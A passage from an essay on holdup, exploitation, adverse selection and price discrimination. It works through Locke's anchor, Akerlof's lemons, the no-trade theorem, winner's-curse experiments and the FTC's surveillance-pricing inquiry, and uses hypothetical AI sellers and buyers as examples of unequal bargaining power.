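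It is hard to tell who gave way. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted revenue before selling shares to the public, that SpaceX wanted to protect an expensive purchase, and that SpaceX may hope to rent OpenAI space in its data centres. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. If so, Anthropic depends on SpaceX for computers while SpaceX's coding tool depends partly on Anthropic's models, so each has a reason to treat the other carefully.

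A court would probably have had little reason to stop the original cutoff. Cursor had substitutes, so it would have failed the *Bronner* test. *Android Auto* might have helped Cursor, since OpenAI offers its models for other companies to build on, but Cursor would still have had to show that OpenAI was dominant and that losing direct access could hinder competition. In the United States, the cutoff looks a little like *Aspen* because it ended a voluntary arrangement, but OpenAI was still willing to sell to Cursor's users, which doesn't suggest it was sacrificing sales to destroy a rival.

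The dispute does show that a long relationship guarantees little. Cursor had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years, but its contract protected it for only eleven weeks after the notice. Guaranteed access to an existing model would also have lost value as better ones appeared, and contracts for models that nobody has built yet are difficult to write.

### If no court can compel the owner

A fixed price of 35 is only a promise if nobody can enforce it, and a court order to share a facility is worth no more. Some protection may remain if the owner wants the investor to come back. Suppose the investor buys a new machine every period. The owner can keep its promise and gain 25 each time, or take the whole 90 once and never deal with the investor again. As with the patient AI in Thompson's model, the choice depends on *δ*, the weight it gives to the next period. Keeping the promise is better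 when

25/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 90,

or when *δ* is at least about 0.72. This protection also disappears once the owner no longer needs what the investor produces.

Williamson suggested that a party can back its promise with a "hostage", something valuable that the other side can keep or destroy if the promise is broken. In the example, the owner gains 65 by breaking its promise once, so the hostage would have to be worth more than 65 to the owner. The hostage guarantees nothing if the owner is strong enough to take it back from the investor.

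An alternative supply is more reliable, provided the owner can't buy it up or shut it down. A company could keep a usable AI model on its own computers, or an electricity company could keep staff who know how to run the grid by hand. These substitutes needn't be as good as the main supply. In the earlier example, a second supplier that charged 30 raised the investor's gain from 5 to 40, so it would be worth the investor paying up to 35 to keep that supplier available, even if it never bought from it. The investor has to arrange this before it becomes dependent, and the expense will look wasteful as long as the owner charges a fair price.

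## Unfair deals that leave both sides better off

The investor who pays 55 for an input does so voluntarily, but may still have good reason to complain about the price. Philosophers call this kind of wrong exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone. Some exploitation, such as slavery, leaves the victim worse off than before. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) discusses a seller who charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker values her life at more than $1,000, so both gain, though she gains less than she would from a fair sale.

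Coercion is about how one party gets the other to agree, whereas exploitation is about whether one party gains unfairly from the agreement. A gunman who makes you sell him your car for what it is worth has coerced you, but the price is fair. The water seller may have exploited the hiker without threatening her. Someone can doubt that Zimmerman's job offer or Feinberg's lecherous millionaire coerces anyone and still call both cases exploitation.

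### Locke's anchor

In his tract *Venditio*, John Locke argued that the just price is the market price in the place where the merchant sells. A merchant may therefore charge more for corn in Dunkirk, where there is nearly a famine, than in Ostend, where there isn't, provided the buyers can afford it. If he charged less in Dunkirk, speculators would buy his corn and resell it at the higher price, and merchants who couldn't make up in good markets for their losses in bad ones would go out of business.

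But suppose anchors usually sell for 100 pounds, and a seller meets the captain of a ship in distress. Locke held that it would be unjust to charge the captain 5,000 just because he will have to pay it. He thought a higher price could be justified by a general shortage, but not by one buyer's desperation.

To keep force out of the example, suppose the crew can get safely ashore in boats, the captain is rich enough to bear the loss of his ship, and the seller had nothing to do with the storm. The captain then has an acceptable alternative to paying, so he buys voluntarily in Olsaretti's sense. If the price is wrong, it must be for some reason other than that he was forced to pay it.

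The captain gets more of the surplus than the seller does, so it is hard to explain the unfairness by saying that the seller takes too much of it. If the ship is worth 20,000 to the captain, the surplus is 20,000 − 100 = 19,900. At a price of 5,000, the captain gains 15,000 and the seller gains 4,900, so the captain gets about three quarters of the surplus. An even split would require a price of 10,050. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the hiker. If she values her life at a million dollars, she gets 99.9% of the surplus, and it would be very odd to conclude that she is exploiting the man with the water.

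### Market price, need and power

Alan Wertheimer, whose account of coercion also relied on what people are entitled to, compared the actual price with the one that informed and unpressured people would reach in a hypothetical competitive market. That price may not be just, all things considered, but neither side takes special advantage of the other's weakness. In the anchor case, this test gives a plausible fair price of about 100, plus the cost of bringing an anchor out in a storm.

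Wertheimer's conditions are probably too strict, though. If you forget your lunch, you will pay more for a sandwich than you otherwise would, but the shop doesn't wrong you by charging its usual price. Another objection, from Jeremy Snyder, is that a market price need not be fair, since even an ideal market might pay some workers less than they need to live. Kuyumcuoğlu (2023) points out in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge in Sweatshop Labor* that Wertheimer could accept this and blame something other than exploitation, such as a corrupt government or a famine.

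Ruth Sample starts from need instead. On her account, A exploits B when A benefits from dealing with B in a way that degrades B or fails to respect B's value as a person. A can do this by neglecting what B needs to live well, taking advantage of an injustice done to B, or treating as a commodity some part of B's life that shouldn't be for sale.

None of these applies to our rich captain. He can meet his needs after paying 5,000, the storm wasn't an injustice, and there is nothing degrading about buying an anchor. Sample's account therefore doesn't seem to explain what is wrong with the price. It implies that the seller would act wrongly if the payment left the captain destitute. Destitution is a good reason to worry more about that case, but rich people can cheat each other too. A duty to be lenient with people in need also creates a moral hazard, since a captain who can rely on it has less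 reason to carry a spare anchor.

Nicholas Vrousalis thinks the wrong is a matter of power rather than fairness. He defines exploitation as domination for self-enrichment. His notion of domination is narrower than Pettit's because it requires the stronger party to use its power. A must get B to treat A's power over B as a reason to do something that enriches A. In his main example, A finds B at the bottom of a pit in the desert and offers to pull her out if she agrees to work for him for $1 a day for the rest of her life.

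The anchor seller has power over the captain and uses it to get rich, so Vrousalis can condemn him. His account has difficulty with a seller who charges 100 and makes a small profit, because that seller has the same power. Richard Arneson imagines a company that is the only supplier of heat in a cold town and charges a fair price. The residents depend on it completely, but it doesn't seem to exploit them. Vrousalis could answer that the residents aren't in any kind of servitude. Kuyumcuoğlu replies that he would then have to explain what servitude is without mentioning unfair prices. That is easy in the pit case, where B spends her life working for A, but much harder in the captain's case, because he pays once and leaves.

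### A good that only one seller can make

Wertheimer's account has a problem when there is no competitive market to use as a benchmark. Kuyumcuoğlu describes a porcelain collector who lacks one rare piece. A shop owner who has it raises the price after hearing how much the collector wants it. The collector feels overcharged, but it is unclear what price to compare this one with. If many shops sold the piece, it wouldn't be rare, and he might not want it.

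A superior AI could put many buyers in the collector's position. Suppose an AI system can design a treatment for a farmer's failing soil, and no human or rival system can produce anything comparable. The treatment is worth 100 to the farmer and costs the AI 1 to supply. The AI charges 98, so the farmer gains 2 and the AI gains 97.

Wertheimer's test leaves open which market to imagine. If many suppliers had the same ability, competition would bring the price down to about 1. If there were still only one supplier, but the farmers were well informed and unpressured, the price could be almost anything up to 100, depending on how much other farmers would pay. Imagining many suppliers also removes the scarcity that market prices are supposed to reflect, and a supplier that had spent a fortune developing its abilities could never recover the money at a price of about 1. The rest of the test, the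 ban on taking special advantage, would stop the AI from setting a personal price for a farmer it knows to be desperate, but the AI could still charge every farmer 98.

An even split sets the price here at 50.5. Gordon Sollars and Fred Englander defend this rule for sweatshops, mainly because it is simple. But under the same rule the anchor seller would charge 10,050, and the rule favours whoever has the better fallback, even if the other side is desperate only because of a burglary.

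Sample's test for exploitation doesn't depend on a market price. If the farmer is financially comfortable, Sample has no objection to a price of 98. If the farmer can't support her family at that price and the AI could charge less, Sample would say the AI exploits her. Sample is stricter about repeated dealings, where the stronger party must, if it can, leave the weaker one with enough to live on. This would matter if the farmer had to buy a new treatment every season.

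Vrousalis doesn't need a market price either, but his verdict depends on how much power the AI has over the farmer. If she can manage without the treatment, the AI has little power over her. Once she has rebuilt her farm around its designs, it has a lot more, for the same reasons that make holdup possible.

On Arneson's own account of fairness, a gain has more weight the more it adds to someone's well-being, the worse that person's life would otherwise be, and the more deserving they are. If the AI has no well-being and nobody else receives its profits, its gain of 97 has no weight, so, strangely, the fairest price is the lowest one at which it would still sell. If it does have well-being, we would have to compare its life with the farmer's, and nobody knows how to do that.

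### The nonworseness problem

Suppose we agree that 5,000 is an unfair price for the anchor. There is still an argument that the seller does nothing seriously wrong by charging it:

1. The seller is allowed to keep his anchor and sell the captain nothing.
2. Selling it for 5,000 is better for both of them than no sale, both consent, and nobody else loses anything.
3. So selling it for 5,000 is not morally worse than refusing to sell.
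4. If an act is not morally worse than something the seller is allowed to do, it isn't seriously wrong.
5. So selling it for 5,000 isn't seriously wrong.

Step 3 is called the nonworseness claim. Wertheimer formulated it but didn't accept it, and most theorists of exploitation doubt it. Joe Horton calls the puzzle "the exploitation problem". When the puzzle is stated this way, it is hard to see which step to give up.

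One could deny step 1. If the crew would otherwise drown, the seller surely isn't allowed to sail away, so the argument shows only that overcharging them is no worse than leaving them to drown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the nonworseness claim can be read this way in general. Perhaps people who sell generators at inflated prices after a hurricane are no worse than people who stay at home, because staying at home is worse than we thought. But this view would take away much of our freedom to refuse. Applied to every beneficial trade, it would oblige people to trade with anyone who wanted to trade with them.

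Matt Zwolinski defends the nonworseness claim. He finds it puzzling that giving someone a little help could be worse than giving none, and thinks it unfair to impose extra duties on a person who is already doing more than morality requires. His view conflicts with the common conviction that exploiting a person can be worse than ignoring him. This conflict is awkward even for defenders of sweatshops such as Benjamin Powell and Zwolinski, who seem to share the intuition that a man acts wrongly if he will rescue a drowning swimmer only for $10,000.

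In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci (2019) argues that "morally worse" is ambiguous. It can mean that the outcome is worse or that the act is more wrong, and an act with a better outcome can still be more wrong. Many people think, for example, that a surgeon mustn't kill one patient to save five, although more people would survive. Because the captain gains, the sale has a better outcome than no sale, but the seller may still be acting wrongly.

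Faraci agrees with Zwolinski that some duties of this form would be absurd. One example is a rule that nobody has to give to charity, but anyone who gives anything must give a tenth of their income. Under that rule, being generous would create a duty to be more generous. But the duty to trade fairly applies to how two parties divide a surplus they create together, not to how much they help each other, so it doesn't arise until they deal.

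The seller may refuse to sell, or sell at a fair price, but may not sell at an unfair one. To hold this, Faraci has to give up the idea that we should prefer people to do whatever is better for everyone involved. A seller who can't bring himself to charge 100 can avoid doing wrong by leaving, even though the captain would happily have paid 5,000 and now loses his ship.

### If the buyer's consent is valid

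Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, reaches much the same conclusion as the nonworseness argument, but for a different reason. He grants that unfair terms are wrong when no other considerations apply, but argues that valid consent removes the wrong. People can consent to worse things than unfair terms. A shop doesn't wrong a well-informed adult by selling him cigarettes, though they will probably harm him.

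Ferguson also compares unfair sales with gifts. He had an old smartwatch that would have sold for about $75, and he thought of offering it to a neighbour for $20 but gave it to her instead. He was entitled to sell it for the full price or give it away, so it would be odd if he couldn't validly accept a price in between.

One might object that a person who sells cheaply as a favour doesn't want more money, whereas a person who accepts unfair terms would gladly take it. Ferguson answers that the buyer often can't tell these sellers apart. If the difference determined whether a seller was wronged, the buyer could wrong one but not the other, despite identical terms and consent, because of a preference he had no way of knowing about.

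Ferguson thinks it is hard to defend the view that the weaker party has a right to fair terms that she can't give up. If rights exist to protect people's interests, she would also have a right that the other party deal with her, because her interest in having some deal is even greater than her interest in having a fair one. Accepting that right would again mean denying step 1.

This argument overlooks that being unable to accept bad terms can help someone. Suppose everyone knows that the captain can't pay more than 200 for an anchor, whatever he agrees to. The seller can then sell for 200 or not at all, and he would rather make a profit of 100 than nothing. The captain saves 4,800 because he can't consent to a higher price. If the seller would have left instead, the captain would have lost his ship because of the same restriction. So whether the weaker party is better off being able to accept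 unfair terms depends on what the stronger party would do otherwise.

For Ferguson, consent is invalid if it results from fraud, from pressure that distorts deliberation, or from coercion. Many rescue cases count as coercion, because a person who ought to save you and threatens not to is threatening to do wrong. Unfair terms then do wrong you, but only because something else has already invalidated your consent. This has the uncomfortable implication that a man who extorts a promise from B while she is in the pit acts wrongly, but less wrongly than one who leaves her there.

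Powell and Zwolinski differ most clearly from Faraci over what a weaker party gives up by agreeing. They argue that sweatshop workers can waive any duty of fairness their employers owe them. Faraci compares this with a debt. If I owe you $100 and will pay only $50, and you take it because you can't get the rest, I still owe you $50. But I have to pay you the $100 whether or not you accept my offer, so by refusing I threaten to do something wrong, and Ferguson could call your consent coerced. An employer who says "take this wage or nothing" threatens only not to hire, which we have assumed is allowed. The analogy works if a worker still has a claim to fair terms after agreeing to worse ones, which is the point in dispute.

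Ferguson therefore gives up the idea that unfairness alone can make a deal wrong. This lets him explain why the well-paid academic in one of his examples, who takes an underpaid second job to fund her photography, doesn't seem to be a victim. The explanation is convincing in her case, but less so for someone who validly consents to a deal with the only possible trading partner they will ever have.

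### When an AI takes nearly all the surplus

The farmer who gains 2 while the AI gains 97 raises three separate questions.

Under Olsaretti's test, the farmer's purchase was voluntary if she can live decently on her present harvest. It was not voluntary, whatever the price, if she bought because refusing would ruin her.

The price was unfair if fairness requires an even split of the surplus. Sample would ask whether the farmer has enough to live on, and Vrousalis would ask whether the AI used power over her. Wertheimer's test gives no answer until someone chooses which hypothetical market to use. I would put most weight on the AI's ability to charge half as much and still make a large profit, but the anchor shows that a share of the surplus can't be the whole explanation. On Ferguson's view, the price could be unfair without wronging the farmer if she understood the terms and nobody deceived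 or threatened her.

Even if the AI wrongs the farmer, it doesn't follow that third parties should prevent the sale. Faraci emphasises that the AI and third parties have different options. The AI can choose the fair price. If third parties can only allow the sale or block it, they should allow it, because blocking it leaves the farmer 2 worse off. Ferguson thinks whether they should block it depends on the overall effect on people in her position.

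Outsiders often have more than two options, though. A government could cap the price at 60. As long as the AI would rather make 59 than nothing, it will still sell, and the farmer will gain 40. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as a reason to regulate a monopolist, such as a lone rescuer, but not a seller in a competitive market, who has no room to cut the price. But the government has to know the AI's costs. If the AI could earn 90 by using the computers for something else, a cap of 60 would end the sale. The AI might also refuse to sell at 60 for a while, hoping to get the cap removed. A court that refused to enforce the contract as unconscionable, meaning unfairly made and grossly unfair, would face similar problems.

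Allen Wood suggests giving resources to vulnerable people instead, so that nobody can exploit them. This works well if the money gives them an acceptable alternative, but less well against a sole supplier. A richer farmer might be willing to pay 150 for the treatment, and the AI could then charge 148. A tax on the AI's profits avoids this. If the government took half of the 97 profit, the AI would still gain 48.5 by selling, and the farmer could receive the tax revenue.

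So far we have assumed, as step 2 requires, that nobody else loses anything. That gets less plausible as the sales add up. If a thousand farmers buy the treatment at 98, they gain 2,000 between them and the AI gains 97,000, which it could spend on land or political influence. Ferguson accepts that harm to third parties can make a transaction wrong even when everyone involved has validly consented. Someone who never bought from the AI could then have a stronger complaint about the sales than any of the farmers.

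## Bargaining with a party that knows more

The farmer who paid 98 for a soil treatment at least knew it was worth 100 to her. Often only the seller knows what a product is worth, or only the buyer knows what a farm will yield. A better-informed party can gain from knowing more about the thing for sale or about the other party.

### Akerlof's used cars

Suppose the quality of a used car is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. An owner will sell for any price at least as high as the quality, and a buyer values each car at 1.5 times its quality. A car of quality 40 is worth 40 to its owner and 60 to the buyer, so both can gain from a sale, and the same is true of the other cars. But only the owner knows a particular car's quality.

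If the buyer offers a price *p*:

- owners sell only cars of quality *p* or less
- the average quality of these cars is *p*/2
- the average car is worth 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to the buyer.

On average, the buyer loses a quarter of whatever he pays. If he offers 60, the cars he can buy are worth an average of 45 to him. If he cuts his offer to 40, owners who value their cars at between 40 and 60 withdraw, and the remaining cars are worth an average of only 30 to him. Since he would expect to lose money at any price, a sensible buyer offers nothing. This example is rescaled from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), where "lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

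The market fails because one side knows the quality and the other doesn't. If neither side knew, an average car would be worth 50 to its owner and 75 to the buyer, so they could trade at 60. When the market fails, they lose an average gain of 25 per car.

The failure depends on the numbers, though. If the buyer valued cars at more than twice their quality, he would gain at any price up to 100. It also matters how bad the worst cars are. Suppose an inspector removes every car below some quality *m*. The average car sold at price *p* then has quality (*m* + *p*)/2, and the buyer at least breaks even if

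0.75(*m* + *p*) ≥ *p*,

or *p* ≤ 3*m*. If *m* is 20, cars of quality up to 60 can change hands. If it is 34, they all can.

Economists call it adverse selection when the people most willing to accept a deal are the ones the other side would rather avoid. The better-informed side isn't always the more powerful one. Akerlof used adverse selection to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. They knew more about their health than insurers did, and each rise in the premium drove away the healthiest of them.

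### When the buyer knows more

Suppose an AI system wants to buy a farm and can predict the farm's yield much better than the owner can. The farm is worth *v* to the owner and 1.5*v* to the AI, which can run it more profitably. The owner knows only that *v* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

The AI offers 60. As far as the owner knows, the farm is worth 50 on average, so this looks like a good price. But the AI would gain from paying 60 only if 1.5*v* is at least 60, which means *v* is at least 40. Farms that meet this condition are worth 70 on average to their owners, so if the AI offers 60 for all of them, the owners lose an average of 10 by selling.

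At a price *p*, the AI wants to buy only farms whose value to the owner, *v*, is at least 2*p*/3. The average value of these farms to their owners is 50 + *p*/3, and the price matches or exceeds that average only if *p* is at least 75. A cautious owner should therefore refuse an offer of 60, even though some of the sales she prevents would have benefited both sides.

Naming her own price helps her, but less than one might hope. Her best price is 112.5, if she can stick to it. The AI then buys only when *v* is at least 75, which happens a quarter of the time, and she gains an average of 25 per sale. The rest of the time there is no sale, even though the AI could always get more value from the farm than she can.

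### Trading on information alone

The AI has a reason to buy the farm besides knowing more about it. If the farm were instead worth the same amount *v* to both sides, the AI would pay a price *p* only when *v* was above *p*, so the owner would lose on every sale.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a general result of this kind, now known as the no-trade theorem. Suppose traders have already made every exchange that would benefit them all, and then each receives some private information. They dislike risk, and they agree on how to interpret the information, meaning that they would assign it the same probability if they knew the true state of the world. If it is also common knowledge that a proposed trade is possible and acceptable to everyone (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), they won't trade.

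The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, after receiving the information, it was common knowledge that everyone wanted some trade and that at least one person would strictly gain from it. They could have agreed beforehand to make that trade whenever this situation arose. Nobody would have expected to lose from the agreement and somebody would have expected to gain, which contradicts the assumption that they had already made every beneficial exchange.

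Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a bet. In the version here, Ann wins a dollar from Ben if a company has a good year and pays him a dollar if it has a bad one. There are five possible signals about the company, and Ann and Ben each learn something different about which one occurred.

| Signal | Probability of this signal and a good year | Probability of this signal and a bad year | What Ann learns | What Ben learns |
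|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. Ann knows it is 3 or 4, so she thinks the probability of a good year is two thirds. Ben knows it is 2 or 3, so he thinks the probability of a bad year is two thirds. If they reason no further, both will bet. Ann might also consider what she can learn from Ben's acceptance, and conclude that she learns nothing because he would accept after either 3 or 4.

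Ann needs to take the reasoning further. Ben would refuse after signal 1, because he would know that a good year was likely. So if Ann had learned "1 or 2" and Ben accepted, the signal would have to be 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Ben should refuse if he learns "4 or 5". Ann can now work out that Ben would refuse if the signal were 4, so his acceptance means that it is 3. The two outcomes are then equally likely, and the bet isn't worth making for anyone who dislikes risk at all.

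Only Ann's reasoning protects her here. If both of them bet naively, they bet after signals 2, 3 and 4, and neither makes money on average. If Ben starts reasoning carefully while Ann doesn't, he stops betting after signal 4, and she loses an average of 10 cents a round, even though he has learned nothing new about the company. So a stronger party that shares all its information about the thing being traded can still profit from better reasoning if the weaker party can't work out what the stronger party's willingness to trade implies.

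The theorem covers trades whose only motive is information. Most real trades also have other motives, and the weaker party often can't tell how much each one contributes to the offer. The owner of the farm may know that the AI could run the farm better, but not whether this is why it wants to buy.

### Acquiring a company

People rarely reason as carefully as the theorem assumes. Samuelson and Bazerman (1984) tested this in *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations* with an exercise called "Acquiring a Company". In one version, a company is worth between $0 and $100 a share under its present management, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the bidder. Only the management knows the value. The numbers are the same as in the used-car example, so the best bid is zero.

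Thaler (1988) reports in *The Winner's Curse* that over 90% of subjects bid something and that most bid between 50 and 75. Financial incentives lowered the bids only a little. Subjects usually reasoned that the company was worth 50 on average to its management and 75 to them, so a price in between would benefit both. They overlooked that the management would turn down a bid of 60 whenever the company was worth more than that. The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the prize the most.

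Experience didn't help much. In a later study that Thaler describes, 69 business students played 20 rounds and saw after each one how much they had made or lost. Only five had learned to bid a dollar or less by the end, and the average bid rose slightly over the last few rounds.

Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested whether people bid too high because they forget that the other side knows more. They removed the other side and had subjects choose a bid, then pick one of 100 face-down cards numbered from 0 to 99. If the bid was at least as high as the card, subjects paid the bid and received 1.5 times the card's number. The average bid was still between 29 and 39, depending on the version. Many people also bid too high in a simpler game where every card was either 0 or 99, so only those two bids were worth considering. But when another group chose among four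 simple lotteries equivalent to bids in a two-value game of this kind, about 80% chose correctly.

Charness and Levin conclude that people have difficulty reasoning about what will be true if a future event occurs, such as their bid succeeding. A warning that the seller knows more might therefore do little good, and the instructions for the original exercise already include one. Showing the weaker party what they would gain or lose with each possible bid would probably be more useful.

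Samuelson and Bazerman found that the informed side made mistakes too. Sellers who could name the price didn't take full advantage of what they knew. A much more intelligent seller would presumably do better, so human experiments may understate how much the weaker party would lose to such a seller.

They also point out that naive bidding leads to more deals than careful bidding, which benefits the two sides as a group. In the version above, a bid of 60 succeeds 60% of the time. Counting failed bids as zero, the seller gains 18 on average and the bidder loses 9, so together they are 9 better off than if the bidder had sensibly stayed out. Naive bidding is therefore better when judged by total wealth, though all of the gain goes to the seller, who was better informed to begin with.

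The careful bidder avoids the loss by giving up good deals. In another version of the exercise, the company is always worth exactly 30 more to the bidder than to the seller. The best bid is then 30, which gains the bidder an average of 15 when the seller accepts. The seller rejects it 70% of the time, even though those companies would also have been worth more to the bidder.

On Olsaretti's account, the unwary bidder overpays voluntarily, because she could have bid nothing and lost nothing. Nobody has lied to her, either. The other sense of "voluntary", which concerns deliberation, seems more relevant here, because she intends to buy the company but does not intend to make a deal that goes through only when the company is worth too little.

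### Guarantees, reputation and advice

Weaker parties can trade without losing money if they find a way to narrow the gap in knowledge or make it matter less.

The simplest way is to make the price depend on quality. If the car's owner agrees to accept 1.2 times the quality, whatever it turns out to be, the owner gains 0.2 times the quality and the buyer gains 0.3 times, so both want to trade every car. A guarantee with a refund works roughly this way. The owner of the farm could similarly ask for 80% of what it eventually earns the AI, which is 1.2*v*. But this requires someone who can measure the quality or the earnings afterwards, and a court that can make the stronger party pay. An AI that ran the farm and kept the accounts could understate what the farm earned.

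Akerlof's second remedy is reputation. Customers know what to expect from a brand name, and they can retaliate by no longer buying if the product disappoints them. Reputation doesn't protect someone who sells her only farm, because she has no further business to withhold. It is also a weak remedy if customers can't tell afterwards whether they got a bad product or had bad luck, or if nobody else sells anything comparable.

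Independent advice can help even if the adviser knows less than the stronger party. Suppose an adviser can tell the owner only whether *v* is above or below 50. Without advice, the lowest price at which she doesn't lose on average is 75, and the AI will pay this only for farms worth at least 50 to their owners. With advice, she can ask for 75 if *v* is above 50 and 37.5 if it is below. The AI will then buy every farm worth at least 25, so three quarters of the farms are sold instead of half. An adviser who is paid by the AI or relies on its forecasts may not help.

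Sometimes the informed party will reveal what it knows without being asked. MIT lecture notes pair Akerlof's result with a "full disclosure principle" that is roughly its inverse. If owners can cheaply prove the quality of their cars, the owners of the best cars will do so. Buyers then assume the remaining cars are worse, which gives the owners of the next-best cars a reason to prove their quality too, and so on down to the worst. For the same reason, the farm's owner could assume the farm is very valuable unless the AI shows her otherwise. But the principle applies only when claims can be proved, and a party that can produce a hundred plausible forecasts could show her only the lowest.

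These remedies can also give power to whoever provides them. Akerlof noted that the institutions that overcome quality uncertainty tend to be large, and that concentrations of power "with ill consequences of their own" can develop. If only one organisation can check what AI systems sell, everyone who buys from those systems will depend on that organisation.

His example of Indian moneylenders shows how knowledge of the other party can have a similar effect. Large city banks had prime rates of 6 to 10%, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50%. The moneylender's knowledge of his customers protected him from competition, because a middleman who borrowed at the bank's rate and tried to undercut him wouldn't know the villagers and would attract the borrowers least likely to repay.

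### A price for each buyer

A seller who knows its customers well enough can also charge each of them a different price. Suppose three buyers value a good at 100, 70 and 30, and each unit costs the seller 20. If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, it has three options worth considering:

| Price | Units sold | Seller's profit | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 80 | 0 |
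| 70 | 2 | 100 | 30 |
| 30 | 3 | 30 | 110 |

It charges 70. The first buyer gains 30, the second gains nothing, and the third does not buy, although the good is worth more to him than it costs to make.

If the seller knows each buyer's reservation price, it can instead charge them 100, 70 and 30. Economists call this perfect price discrimination. All three now get the good, and the total surplus rises from 130 to 140. But the seller's profit rises from 100 to 140, and the buyers gain nothing. (Whether such a division is fair is the question the soil treatment raised.)

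Perfect discrimination is difficult in practice. The third buyer could buy at 30 and resell to the first at 60, unless the seller can stop him. The first buyer could hide how much she wants the good. If a second seller offered the same good at the same cost, the two would have a reason to undercut each other for every buyer until prices approached 20 and the buyers kept almost all of the 140. A better-informed seller therefore needs some market power, or customers who don't know their alternatives, to set prices using what it knows about them.

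### What partial knowledge can do

A seller usually knows something about its customers without knowing everything. It might be able to sort them into groups and charge each group a different price. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out every division of the surplus that sorting could produce. Three limits are easy to see:

- Buyers can't gain less than zero in total, because they can refuse to buy.
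- The seller can't make less than its best single-price profit, here 100, because it can ignore the groups.
- The two together can't gain more than the whole surplus, here 140.

They show that, surprisingly, any division within these three limits is possible for some way of sorting the buyers. In this example, the buyers as a whole can end up with anything from 0 to 40, compared with 30 under a single price.

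To see how the buyers could get 40, suppose there are eight of each type. One group contains all eight who value the good at 30, one who values it at 70 and one who values it at 100. The seller makes a profit of 10 × 10 = 100 from this group at a price of 30 and 2 × 50 = 100 at a price of 70, so it loses nothing by charging 30. The other group contains the remaining seven buyers at 70 and seven at 100. The seller's best price there is still 70, for a profit of 14 × 50 = 700. Its total profit is 800, the same as with a single price. The buyers gain 110 in the first group and 210 in the second, a total of 320, or 40 for every three buyers.

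The seller could also learn things that leave everyone worse off or no better off. At the extreme, some ways of sorting buyers leave them with nothing and the seller with only its original 100, because it charges high prices that drive many buyers away.

So more information about buyers doesn't necessarily hurt them. The outcome depends on who sorts them into groups. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that gives sellers only the information that most benefits consumers. A company seeking to profit from the information would instead sell as much of it as possible. A seller that gathers its own data has even less reason to stop at a grouping that gives buyers 40 when it could learn enough to keep all 140.

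Even under the benevolent grouping, one of the eight buyers who value the good at 70 pays 30, while the other seven pay 70. Bergemann and colleagues point out in a footnote that such a scheme has to assign identical buyers to different groups at random, so buyers who knew how it worked would still have a reason to hide how much they wanted the good.

### A buyer with nothing to gain

Under perfect price discrimination, the first buyer pays 100 for something worth exactly 100 to her, so she would be just as well off refusing. Economic models, including the one by Bergemann and colleagues, usually assume she accepts anyway. A real seller could persuade her by charging 99.99.

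On Olsaretti's account, whether this purchase is voluntary depends on the buyer's alternative, as it did with the farmer's purchase, and not on how the gain is divided. If the buyer can live perfectly well without the good, she buys voluntarily even though the whole gain goes to the seller, just as someone can choose voluntarily between two equally good lunches.

The answer changes if refusing would be terrible. The desperate buyer in the earlier calculations had a reservation price of 140. A seller who knows this can charge 140 and leave her at −40, the same as if she refused. She is as indifferent as the first buyer, but both of her options are bad, and if they are bad enough she doesn't choose voluntarily. How bad they are matters much more than her indifference between them.

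The first buyer's indifference gives her one advantage, because she loses nothing by refusing to pay 100, while the seller loses 80. If she can convince the seller that she will refuse any price above 60, it should sell to her for 60. Perfect discrimination therefore assumes that the seller can make a final offer, as well as know how much each customer values what it sells. A buyer who deals with the seller repeatedly might build a reputation for refusing, but a seller that can predict her behaviour well will know whether she is bluffing.

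She also needs to know that the price was set for her individually. If she assumes that everyone pays 100, she has no reason to look for a lower price under another name or to ask what her neighbour paid.

### Personal prices in practice

In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, ordered eight companies to provide information about surveillance pricing, the FTC's term for using personal data to set prices. The FTC staff's first research summaries (2025) drew on documents from six of them, including Mastercard, McKinsey and Accenture. These six supply pricing tools and advice to other businesses and had at least 250 clients between them, including grocers, clothing shops and hardware stores.

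The tools can use a shopper's location, past purchases and browsing, including how far she scrolls and where she moves her mouse. They can lead her to pay more without raising the listed price. A pharmacy might withhold a discount from regular customers because it expects them to buy anyway. A shop might infer that someone is a new parent in a hurry and show expensive baby thermometers first. In that case, two shoppers who compared prices for the same thermometer would find no difference.

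*Will This Be on the Exam* (2025), a note by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, emphasises that these examples are hypothetical, and some of the companies denied that their tools set individual prices. Several suppliers claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5%, and several claimed that profit margins rose by 1 to 4%. These figures come from companies that sell the tools, and they don't measure how much more one customer pays than another, since margins can also rise when costs fall.

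The commissioners voted 3–2 to release the summaries, according to National Law Review (2025). The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) objects that the majority rushed them out just before a change of president. Ferguson (not the philosopher who wrote about consent) later became the FTC's chair and promised a complete report.

Consumer Reports and two campaign groups measured price differences on the grocery delivery service Instacart in a test published in December 2025. Several hundred volunteers looked up the same groceries from the same shops at the same time. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for an item was as much as 23% above the lowest. The total for an identical basket typically varied by about 7%. Instacart said it had assigned the prices at random and hadn't used personal data, and it ended its price tests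 later that month.

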